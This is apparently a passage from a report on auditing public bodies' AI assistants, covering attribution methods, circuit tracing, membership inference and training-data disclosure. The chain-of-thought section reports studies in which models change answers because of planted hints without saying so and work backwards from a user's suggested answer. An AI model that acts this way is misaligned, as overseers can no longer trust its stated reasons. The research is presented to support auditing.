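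Choosing which group of texts to remove is difficult. Removing every text about welfare would almost certainly change the assistant's answer, but it wouldn't help a claimant much in finding out where the statement came from. An investigator should therefore define the groups before seeing any scores, using categories that matter to the dispute, such as the office's own publications, other government guidance and advice sites. Otherwise, the investigator can too easily keep enlarging a group until removing it changes the answer.

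### What an auditor may write

We can report a high influence score as the method's result, but we need other evidence to say that the scored text caused the answer.

| What the auditor has found | What the auditor may write | What the auditor may not write |
|---|---|---|
| One page scores far above the random documents | "Of the pages scored, this method ranks page X as the most influential." | "The answer came from page X." |
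| The top page also states the rule | "Page X supports the statement and has a high influence score." | "The model learned the rule from page X." |
| Two gradient methods choose the same page | "Two related methods agree." | "Independent tests confirm the source." |
| No page stands out | "The method found no influential page among those scored." | "The training data did not influence the answer." |
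| Repeated retraining without a group of pages makes the answer less likely | "These pages together make the answer more likely in models trained this way." | "Each of these pages influenced the answer." |

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair payments to rights holders or to blaming the wrong source. An auditor should therefore ask for a retraining test before naming a publisher or an official. A supplier that fine-tuned its assistant on a small set of letters could train several copies with the disputed letters and several without them, using matching random settings, and compare the probability of the answer between the two groups.

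If retraining isn't possible, the entry in the case file might read: "We used EK-FAC on the final checkpoint to score 10,000 candidate pages and 500 random pages for the statement about means-testing. Page 4,117 had the highest score and states the rule. We did not retrain the model, so we do not know whether it would have given the same answer without this page."

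## Looking inside the model

Repeated retraining can show that a group of pages makes the means-testing statement more likely, but not how the model gets from the caseworker's question to that statement. Interpretability research studies the calculations in between. It can't identify a source document, but it may show whether the model wrote "ten working days" because it had learned something about review times or because sentences about reviews often end with a number of days.

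### Features

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because most of the model's artificial neurons take part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that each correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that finds these patterns. It approximates the activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features:

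x ≈ b + a(1) × d(1) + a(2) × d(2) + … + a(n) × d(n)

Each d is a list of numbers representing one feature, each a measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training brings the sum as close to x as possible while keeping nearly every a at zero. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 128 of them active at a time, to approximate lists of 3,584 numbers from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

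Researchers or another language model then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A label can leave out a lot. In the example below, one of the features labeled "Texas" responds mainly to texts about law and government in Texas.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a model with concepts built into its design. The score it gives each possible next token is an exact sum that includes a contribution from each concept, so nobody has to estimate those contributions afterwards. But its developers don't claim to measure the causal influence of training documents across trillions of tokens.

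### One graph, from prompt to answer

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a set of case studies on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

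To find out, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to the answer and the connections between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to make one:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features reproduce the output of the model's multilayer perceptron layers. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Putting these features in place of the original neurons gives a "replacement model".
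2. Run the chosen prompt. Add error terms wherever the replacement differs from the original, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.
3. Calculate the strength of each connection by multiplying the activity of the first feature by the weight that links it to the second.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains.
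5. Group features with similar meanings by hand.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and connects with a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The connection then has a strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The strengths of all the incoming connections add up to the "Austin" feature's total input.

In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group together promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

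Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The group that promotes capitals weakens, while "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress the group that promotes capitals | The model continues with something other than a capital |
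| Replace "Texas" with "California" features, taken from the same prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing because swapping one state for another would not have produced the new state's capital if the model had only recalled a sentence about Dallas.

However, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The replacement can also be inaccurate. On a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts.

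The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier token and not another. This is a serious gap for the benefits answer, because the model had to find the right sentence in a long policy to write "21". A graph would show that the number came from the policy, but not how the model found it.

### Familiar names and invented answers

One case study is directly relevant to statements without a source. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthen these "can't answer" features.

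The name Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for a question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can produce a wrong answer without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features although the model could not supply a correct answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It had also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

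Something similar may explain the ten working days. Housing-support reviews are a familiar subject, and this could have suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model had never learned how long this office takes. Nobody has tested that kind of question, and the Karpathy test would not show whether the assistant knew the figure or guessed it. Suppressing the "known answer" features sometimes made the model uncertain about Michael Jordan's sport, which it knew, so the assistant might stop giving the figure in either case.

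The mechanism is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features' activity by far more than its normal level to get these effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan.

### Tracing a long conversation

A graph with separate features for every token becomes unmanageable in a long conversation. Der and colleagues instead average the activations over each turn and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Averaging removes most of the detail about single words but keeps properties of the whole turn, such as topic and tone. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens in total, a graph covering four layers would start with about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

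The researchers tested whether such a graph can find the instruction behind an answer. They wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight queries that each matched one paragraph. For each query, they measured how much of the system prompt's total attribution went to the matching paragraph, and compared this with the same paragraph's share when the user asked only for a few sentences addressed to the reader.

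| Query | Matching paragraph | Share with neutral query | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and creator | Its identity | 20.2% | 1.8 |
| A user who feels hopeless | Give a crisis hotline | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| 347 multiplied by 28 | Show the working | 6.2% | 0.8 |
| The coming presidential election | Don't discuss politics | 8.5% | 0.6 |
| The Olympics in August 2025 | Knowledge ends in January 2025 | 5.1% | 0.5 |
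| A carbonara recipe | Decline cooking questions | 9.1% | 0.5 |
| A sonnet about the sea | Offer a haiku | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| Fish near coral reefs | Give expert answers on marine biology | 13.8% | 0.3 |

The share rose in all eight cases, but only slightly. For the multiplication, the matching paragraph reached 7.0 per cent, still below the 8.3 per cent that an equal split among the 12 paragraphs would give. An investigator who picked the paragraph with the largest share would often choose the wrong one, so the comparison with a neutral query is essential. Features for individual tokens gave almost the same rises, from 0.4 to 1.9 points, so averaging makes the graph smaller but no better at finding the right paragraph. If an investigator suspects one instruction, removing it and asking again is a simpler test.

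Der and colleagues also traced a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and then produced repetitive nonsense. The graph linked the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and linked that feature to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. They built this explanation by hand, for one conversation. In 300 other conversations, they changed features and compared the effects with those predicted by the strengths in the graphs. The predicted direction was nearly always right, but the predicted sizes were less accurate for averaged features and for longer conversations.

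### Active features that don't affect the answer

Finding a concept inside a model doesn't show that the answer depended on it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs that end at an internal concept instead of the next word. Removing the features behind the concept weakened it but mostly left the model's words unchanged. Removing the features behind the next word changed that word in 92 to 100 per cent of cases but had almost no effect on the concept. So a feature for "guessing" could be active while the assistant writes "ten" without influencing the choice of number.

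In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's features helps to predict what it will do. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Giving the agent a sparse autoencoder, or either of two other tools that describe activations, did not improve its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. This held for both models they studied and for three AI systems used as the agent.

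The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but seldom connected them. One tool describes activations in ordinary sentences, and its descriptions gave the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. The researchers did not let the agent alter the model's features, because that would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against interventions like exchanging Texas for California. It does mean a list of active features is weak evidence in a case file unless someone has changed those features and recorded the effect.

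### Which training data formed a component

Researchers have begun to use influence functions to estimate how a training document changed a part of the model instead of an answer.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applied this to induction heads, components that help a model copy patterns from its context. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. The method replaces the answer's log-probability in the influence formula with a score for how well the component performs its function, and uses only that component's weights.

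The researchers tested the estimates on four small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Induction heads formed later when the models were prevented from learning from the most influential examples, at most 10 per cent of the total, and sooner when those examples were repeated. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were repetitive computer text, such as XML and LaTeX, and one was almost entirely "Aczg" repeated.

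The timing changed, but the heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the influential examples. They still developed when the researchers masked a random 95 per cent of the examples during the critical period. So even for a single component, the training data as a whole mattered more than any particular document. For the benefits answer, this method might correctly show that the ability to copy "21" from the policy came partly from XML files unrelated to housing, but that would be of little use to the claimant.

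A supplier might want to know which training examples made its assistant too reassuring, a habit that shows up in many different answers. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a direction in the model's activations that represents such a trait, and estimates how each example changes the activity along it. This makes the result depend less on the wording of a single answer. When the researchers traced a violent reply about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to features for legal terms and tax relief, while their method pointed to features for criminality and conspiracy theories.

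Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on four datasets, each made up of half normal and half harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. They then retrained the model without the examples each method ranked highest, and had another model score its replies for "evil". On every dataset, the score fell more with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions.

A much faster version just compares each example's activations with the trait's direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of 1,170, but it sometimes failed when the harmful examples looked nothing like the behaviour they caused, as with mistakes in school mathematics. On real conversations written by volunteers, though, the fast version did best:

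| Training data | "Evil" score | Ability to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All the conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| The 5 per cent that the fast version ranked safest | 0.8 | 67 |

These tests remove groups of examples and measure a general trait, so they don't confirm that any one example caused a particular reply.

### The model's own account of its reasons

A reasoning model's written steps, often called a chain of thought, may not match how it reached the answer. In a simple test, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph instead showed one path that estimated a total of around 92 and another that worked out that the last digit must be 5. The model had learned to explain addition from texts in which people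 explain it, separately from learning to add.

In another case, the model had to multiply a cosine it couldn't calculate by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

Researchers can look for such omissions on a larger scale by adding hints to questions, as Zhou and colleagues did with users' suggested answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) measures how often the explanation names the hint as a reason in cases where the hint changed the answer to the hinted one.

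In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. A second method, which searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to three other models, gave an average of 82.6 per cent.

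| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag labels it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results for the professor probably differ because the second method accepted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet checked whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. Sonnet's check is the relevant one for an investigator, because a model can mention the professor and still present the answer as its own conclusion.

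The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. A 2025 Anthropic study with similar hints reported 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition and possible updates to the model. Young ran each prompt only once, so some answers may have changed by chance.

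A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young interprets this as suppression, although there is little reason for a short answer to a multiple-choice question to mention a hint. Either way, an office that saves only the final answer may lose the model's only mention of what influenced it, so the record should include the reasoning if the service returns it.

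Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't make the reasoning false. A short text can't include everything that affected a calculation, so it may be incomplete but accurate. When they replaced reasoning that didn't mention the hint with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. They also generated 16 explanations for each question. The chance that at least one mentioned the professor hint was close to 90 per cent for one small model but below 50 per cent for two others. Generating more explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in data tags or visual marks.

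The objection is sound, but it is little help to an investigator. If a hint appears in one explanation out of ten, there is an 81 per cent chance that it will appear in at least one of 16, but the office has saved only one. If that one leaves out the decisive passage, it doesn't answer the claimant's question, even if everything in it is true. An explanation can also include steps that didn't produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written steps and still reach the right answer, so the written steps can't be the ones that produced it.

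A stated reason is still useful because it predicts what would happen if the reason were absent. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that tests such predictions by editing the prompt. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", wrong answers fell from 26 out of 30 to 1. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

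Suppose the benefits assistant explains that it gave ten working days because the caseworker had asked for a polite tone. The investigator can test that reason by running the assistant repeatedly with and without the request, as was done for the policy file, and cite the result in the case file.

### Who can use these methods

Reading or changing a model's features requires access to its weights, so a public body that rents a commercial assistant can't draw an attribution graph of it and would have to ask the developer for one.

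Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces these graphs for popular models with public weights, and the website Neuronpedia displays them. The investigator also needs a transcoder or similar dictionary for the exact model in the log. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained researcher can usually understand a graph within one or two hours, and that testing it takes longer.

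An audit should not treat an unremarkable graph as a clean result. Lindsey and colleagues warn of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss important reasoning inside a model. If an investigator draws a graph for "ten" and finds no sign of a guess, the case file should record only that this method found none.

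## What can be shown when the training data is closed

Most commercial assistants that a public body can rent run on models with secret training data. Suppose the benefits office's assistant is one of them, and a housing charity believes its online guide was the source of the statement about means-testing. The investigator can't search the training data for the guide or estimate the guide's influence. Wührl and colleagues point out that this secrecy also prevents writers from exercising their rights and puts users at risk of plagiarism.

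An outsider can still test the model for signs that it was trained on the guide, try to get it to reproduce the guide's text, and read what the provider is required to publish. The office can also choose a more traceable model next time.

### Has the model seen this text?

Membership inference tests from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call a text that was in the data a member. The basic test uses the loss, averaged over the tokens in the text:

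loss = −(1/T) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token T | tokens 1 to T−1)]

Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the test classifies a text as a member if its loss is below a threshold. Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a phrase in the guide probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −4.6, and dividing by four and reversing the sign gives a loss of 1.15. This is below a threshold of 1.5, so the test would classify the phrase as a member.

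But a phrase can also have a low loss because it is ordinary. Other tests therefore try to adjust for how predictable the text is. One subtracts the loss that a different model gives the same text. Another divides the loss by the text's size after compression with the program zlib, since repetitive text compresses well.

Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports five tests on Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. On the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the loss test scored 0.513 across the whole collection and the best of the five scored 0.558. Only computer code gave scores above 0.6.

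One reason is that developers train on most pretraining text only about once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained one small model for a single pass over a full dataset and another, from scratch, for two passes over half of it. The total amount of training was the same, but the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 with the second pass.

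Text outside the training data also shares a lot of wording with text inside it. In Duan and colleagues' study, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia passages also appeared in the training data. The charity's guide probably shares many phrases with government pages, so a low loss on the guide might come from training on those pages rather than on the guide itself.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models on random selections of text to find out whether a stronger test would work. They could then compare the tested model's loss on any passage with the losses of models trained with and without that passage. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 in ordinary training conditions. Nobody could afford to do this for a large commercial model, and many services don't return the probabilities that even the basic loss test needs.

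### How the comparison texts can fake success

Some published tests have much higher scores, but *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that these can be misleading. WikiMIA, a popular test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after 2023. The paper uses a rule that finds the latest date in each passage and calls the passage a member if that date is before 2023.

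| Method on WikiMIA | Members it caught, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Best published test, using a model | 43.2% |
| The date rule, using no model | 52.3% |
| A classifier that reads only the words, using no model | 94.7% |

Simple methods also beat the published tests on seven other datasets without querying a language model. A gap of only one month was enough to distinguish some texts. Research papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase used in submissions to one conference.

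The charity could easily make this mistake by comparing its 2022 guide with its 2026 edition. The 2026 edition has new benefit rates, which any model trained before 2026 will predict less well, whether or not its training data included the 2022 guide.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, removed such differences as far as they could. They used OLMo 2 models, whose full training data they could search, and matched members and non-members in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. A classifier given only the words did no better than guessing. Of 18 membership tests, the best reached an average AUC of 0.68, and the simple zlib test was as good as any other. When the researchers chose members at random instead, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42.

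The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on exercises from purpose-built mathematics datasets but only 0.59 on all other text, including the ordinary web text that a charity's guide most resembles.

Repetition makes text easier to detect, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of sentences in two public training collections. On a small OLMo 2 model, the loss test scored 0.60 for sentences from the middle of six novels and 0.83 for 12 famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. Because famous lines appear in so many places, the test can't separate the effect of training on a particular copy from the effect of the line's general fame. Replacing the comparison sentences with ones in a different style raised the score for the same famous lines, on the same model, from 0.83 to 0.94.

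Nik Khah also gave the same sentences to two models whose training data contained different numbers of copies of each sentence. This comparison holds the sentence's style and difficulty constant. Within each novel, the difference in the number of copies explained less than one per cent of the variation in the difference between the two models' losses.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that better tests won't solve the problem for a text that is already published. To know how often a test would wrongly indicate that the provider trained on a guide, the charity would need guides that were just as likely to be in the training data but definitely weren't. It has no way to sample such guides.

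To create a fair comparison, a publisher could draw one code at random from a list of 1,000, print it in its online policy and keep the other 999 secret. A later model that had not seen the published code would have a one in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all the others. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, writes that such planted strings, called canaries, work well but have to be in place before publication. Even then, a code that appears on only one page might leave no measurable trace.

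### Tests that read the model's internals

Several methods published in 2026 look inside the model for signs that it was trained on a given text. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) measures how confident the model is at each layer, how narrowly its attention focuses and how much its activations change from one layer to the next. For a Pythia model with a billion weights, this gives 2,085 numbers per text. The paper then trains a classifier on these numbers, using texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

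On passages from Wikipedia, medical papers and a technology forum, the method in *Neural Breadcrumbs* scored between 0.59 and 0.90, depending on the model, while the loss test scored about 0.5. The results are impressive because members and non-members came from the same sources. But a classifier with so many measurements can learn any difference between two sets of text. *Leak It* (2026) used the same collection of test passages, and its method, with an AUC of 0.57, did no better than a classifier that used only the text. So some of the success of *Neural Breadcrumbs* may come from differences between the texts themselves.

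The classifier also recognised only 13 to 27 per cent of members after light rewording, so the method would probably miss the guide's content if the model had learned it from a paraphrase on another site.

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, report an AUC of up to 0.996 from attention patterns alone. That score is weak evidence that attention reveals membership, because it comes from WikiMIA, where a text's words are enough to tell whether it is a member, without using a model. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) uses gradients, and acknowledges that differences in difficulty between texts make the method less accurate on a new dataset.

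Braun tried to subtract the part of the signal that comes from differences between the texts, but the correction varied more than the chance variation it was meant to be tested against. One result had looked significant, but its p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction. The method found nothing even in models that their developers had deliberately trained on the test items, so it may be too weak to detect a real trace. Braun leaves open whether models have an internal signal of familiarity.

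All these methods need the model's weights, and a provider willing to run them for the office could simply search its training data instead.

### When the model reproduces the text

If a model continues a text in its original words, that is stronger evidence that it was trained on the text than a low loss is. *Leak It* gave a Pythia model the beginning of each document and sampled several continuations. The best one recovered at least half of the real continuation for 18 per cent of documents in the training data and 4 per cent of documents outside it.

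If half the documents an investigator tests are members, about 82 per cent of those that reach this mark will be members (18 out of 22). If only one in ten is a member, the figure falls to 33 per cent. The 4 per cent of non-members that reach the mark probably do so because they contain standard wording that also appears elsewhere, so the investigator should look at what the model reproduced as well as how much. Reproducing a standard privacy notice proves very little, while reproducing three paragraphs of the charity's own case studies would be hard to explain without a copy in the training data.

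*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long, nearly word-for-word passages of some books from four commercial models. When a model reproduces such a passage with no copy in its context and no web search, that is very strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. It doesn't show whether the passage came from the book itself, a pirated copy or a website that quoted it, or whether the training data contained passages the model didn't reproduce.

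The amount of text that can be recovered varies widely between books. In 404 Media's report on a study of Meta's Llama models, one of the researchers says there are "lots of books for which it has essentially nothing". As with *Sandman Slim*, failing to recover any of the charity's guide is no evidence that the guide was absent from the training data.

### Song lyrics in a Munich court

A German court has accepted reproduced text as evidence of what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). The court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to their writers.

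The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's output. According to its press release, the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the model must have memorised them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of the tokens in memorised content were "often close to 100%". The press release treats it as given that the lyrics were in the training data, and the court inferred from the output only that they were still in the model.

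This mattered legally. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that the court held both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its output to be infringing copies. OpenAI had relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows copying text to analyse it. The court rejected this defence because a copy that remains in the finished model no longer serves any analysis.

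The reasoning would not help the charity much, because thousands of people could independently write that housing support is means-tested, whereas a song lyric has hundreds of words in a fixed order. The decision also concerns only the nine songs, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

The ruling is also not final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the music site laut.de, reported that GEMA had also largely won a case against the music generator Suno. During those proceedings, Suno admitted that it had used the song "Forever Young" while developing its model. An admission like this is better evidence of what was in the training data than any membership test,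 but few people who want to trace an answer can afford a lawsuit to get one.

### What providers must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The summary must name large public datasets and describe other sources, such as licensed data, user data and AI-generated text. It must also list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content collected, though small companies can give a shorter list. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

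California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary covers the sources or owners of the data, the period of collection, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law does not require developers to publish the data or say whether it includes a particular page.

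The published description of OLMo 2's training data, which Shi and colleagues summarise, is a useful example of what readers can learn from a list of datasets. Ai2 didn't write it to comply with either law, and it names the datasets used at each stage of training, which is more detail than many developers would like to give.

| Tracing question | What the list of datasets answers |
|---|---|
| Did the model learn from Wikipedia? | Yes, in two stages of training |
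| Did it learn from people's conversations with chatbots? | Yes, post-training included a collection called WildChat |
| Was the charity's guide in the data? | Perhaps, since the data includes a large collection of web pages |
| Which edition of the guide was it? | No answer |
| Did the guide influence the statement about means-testing? | No answer |

An investigator can search OLMo 2's training data for the guide, but usually can't get further than the summary with a closed model. The EU's list of domains might show that a provider collected text from a large government website. A small charity's site is unlikely to be in the top 10 per cent, so its absence from the list would not mean that the provider had not collected its text.

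A summary is more useful for ruling sources out. If a provider's data collection ended in December 2025, the model can't have learned a rule from a page first published in February 2026, so the investigator should look for that rule in the context.

### What a public body can buy

An office that expects to have to explain its letters can ask for traceability when it chooses a model. It could keep a closed model and ask the vendor for search access to the training data, which wouldn't affect the quality of the answers because the model stays the same. The vendor may refuse, since the contents of its training data are commercially valuable and may expose it to lawsuits. As a compromise, the vendor or an independent auditor could run the office's searches and report the number of matches.

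The contract should specify how to run these searches, because a badly run search can find no matches for text that is in the data. Nik Khah starts every batch with a sentence known to be in the data, since a broken index also returns zero matches. The index should cover every stage of training; the one Nik Khah used for OLMo 2 left out the final part of pretraining. Search passages should also be short. Sentences of 10 to 16 words worked well, but a 140-word paragraph typically returned nothing, even from novels with many copies in the data, because the copies differed in formatting.

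A buyer who chooses a model with open data does not need the vendor's permission to search that data. Shi and colleagues compared five families of such models and found that only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 gave full access to the data from pretraining through post-training. Another option is Apertus, which has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They published the scripts for preparing its training data, so a buyer may have to rebuild and index the data before searching it. They also excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling. If the charity's site had opted out, this could help the charity rule it out as a source, but not copies of its guide elsewhere.

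Models with public training data are weaker than the best models whose data is closed. When Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it described the 32-billion-weight version as narrowing the gap with the best models of similar size whose weights, but not data, are public. The leading commercial models are stronger still. How much this matters depends on the task. In the test on Thai court cases, a small open model invented far more statute sections than the best commercial one, but an assistant that only has to find a deadline in an uploaded policy needs much less knowledge from training.

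The office can measure the difference by giving both models a few hundred old questions and having caseworkers mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If a model gets 5 per cent of 200 questions wrong, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. A gap of one point between the two models could therefore easily be due to chance, but a gap of ten points would be a good reason to keep the stronger one.

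A model can be trained to name its sources, but the names may be less specific than a buyer expects. DEBUGLM names only a dataset, so it might answer "web pages" for the means-testing statement, and the charity would learn nothing from that. Its developer also has to label the data before training, so a buyer can't add the feature to a finished model.

Models trained to cite their context, such as LongCite, make it easier to check the 21-day deadline against the policy, but their citations don't trace what the models learned in training.

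| Option | What it makes traceable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with search access | Matching text in the training data, if the index is complete | Depends on the vendor's cooperation |
| Open-data model | Matching text, and influence estimates if the office can pay for the computing | Weaker answers on harder tasks |
| Model that names its training dataset | The broad type of source | Special training, and labels too broad for most disputes |
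| Model that cites its context | Documents that support the answer | Missing or misleading citations |

The best choice for the benefits office is probably a strong closed model with complete logs and a contractual right to have the training data searched, if a vendor will agree to those terms. If none will, an open-data model is worth testing for letters that mostly restate the office's own policy, because a caseworker can check those answers against the file and an investigator can search the training data for anything the file doesn't cover.

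## Auditing a public body's use of language models

Complete logs and a contractual right to search the training data help only if somebody uses them. One possible user is a public audit office, which checks how government bodies spend money and run their services. Several audit offices have examined AI since 2025, but mainly policies, purchasing and security, and much less the individual answers.

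### Ontario's test of AI note-takers

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports on an audit that ran from January to November 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read strategies and purchasing documents, and checked a selection of AI projects against the province's rules. They also used network data showing which AI websites staff had visited.

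They came closest to tracing with AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical appointment and write the notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had sent vendors the same two simulated recordings of appointments. Medical professionals then compared each vendor's notes with the recordings. The auditors reviewed these evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that Supply Ontario approved, and found that every vendor's notes had at least one kind of error:

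| Problem in the notes | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Key details about the patient's mental health missing in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented content, such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| Mental health details missing in both tests | 6 of 20 |

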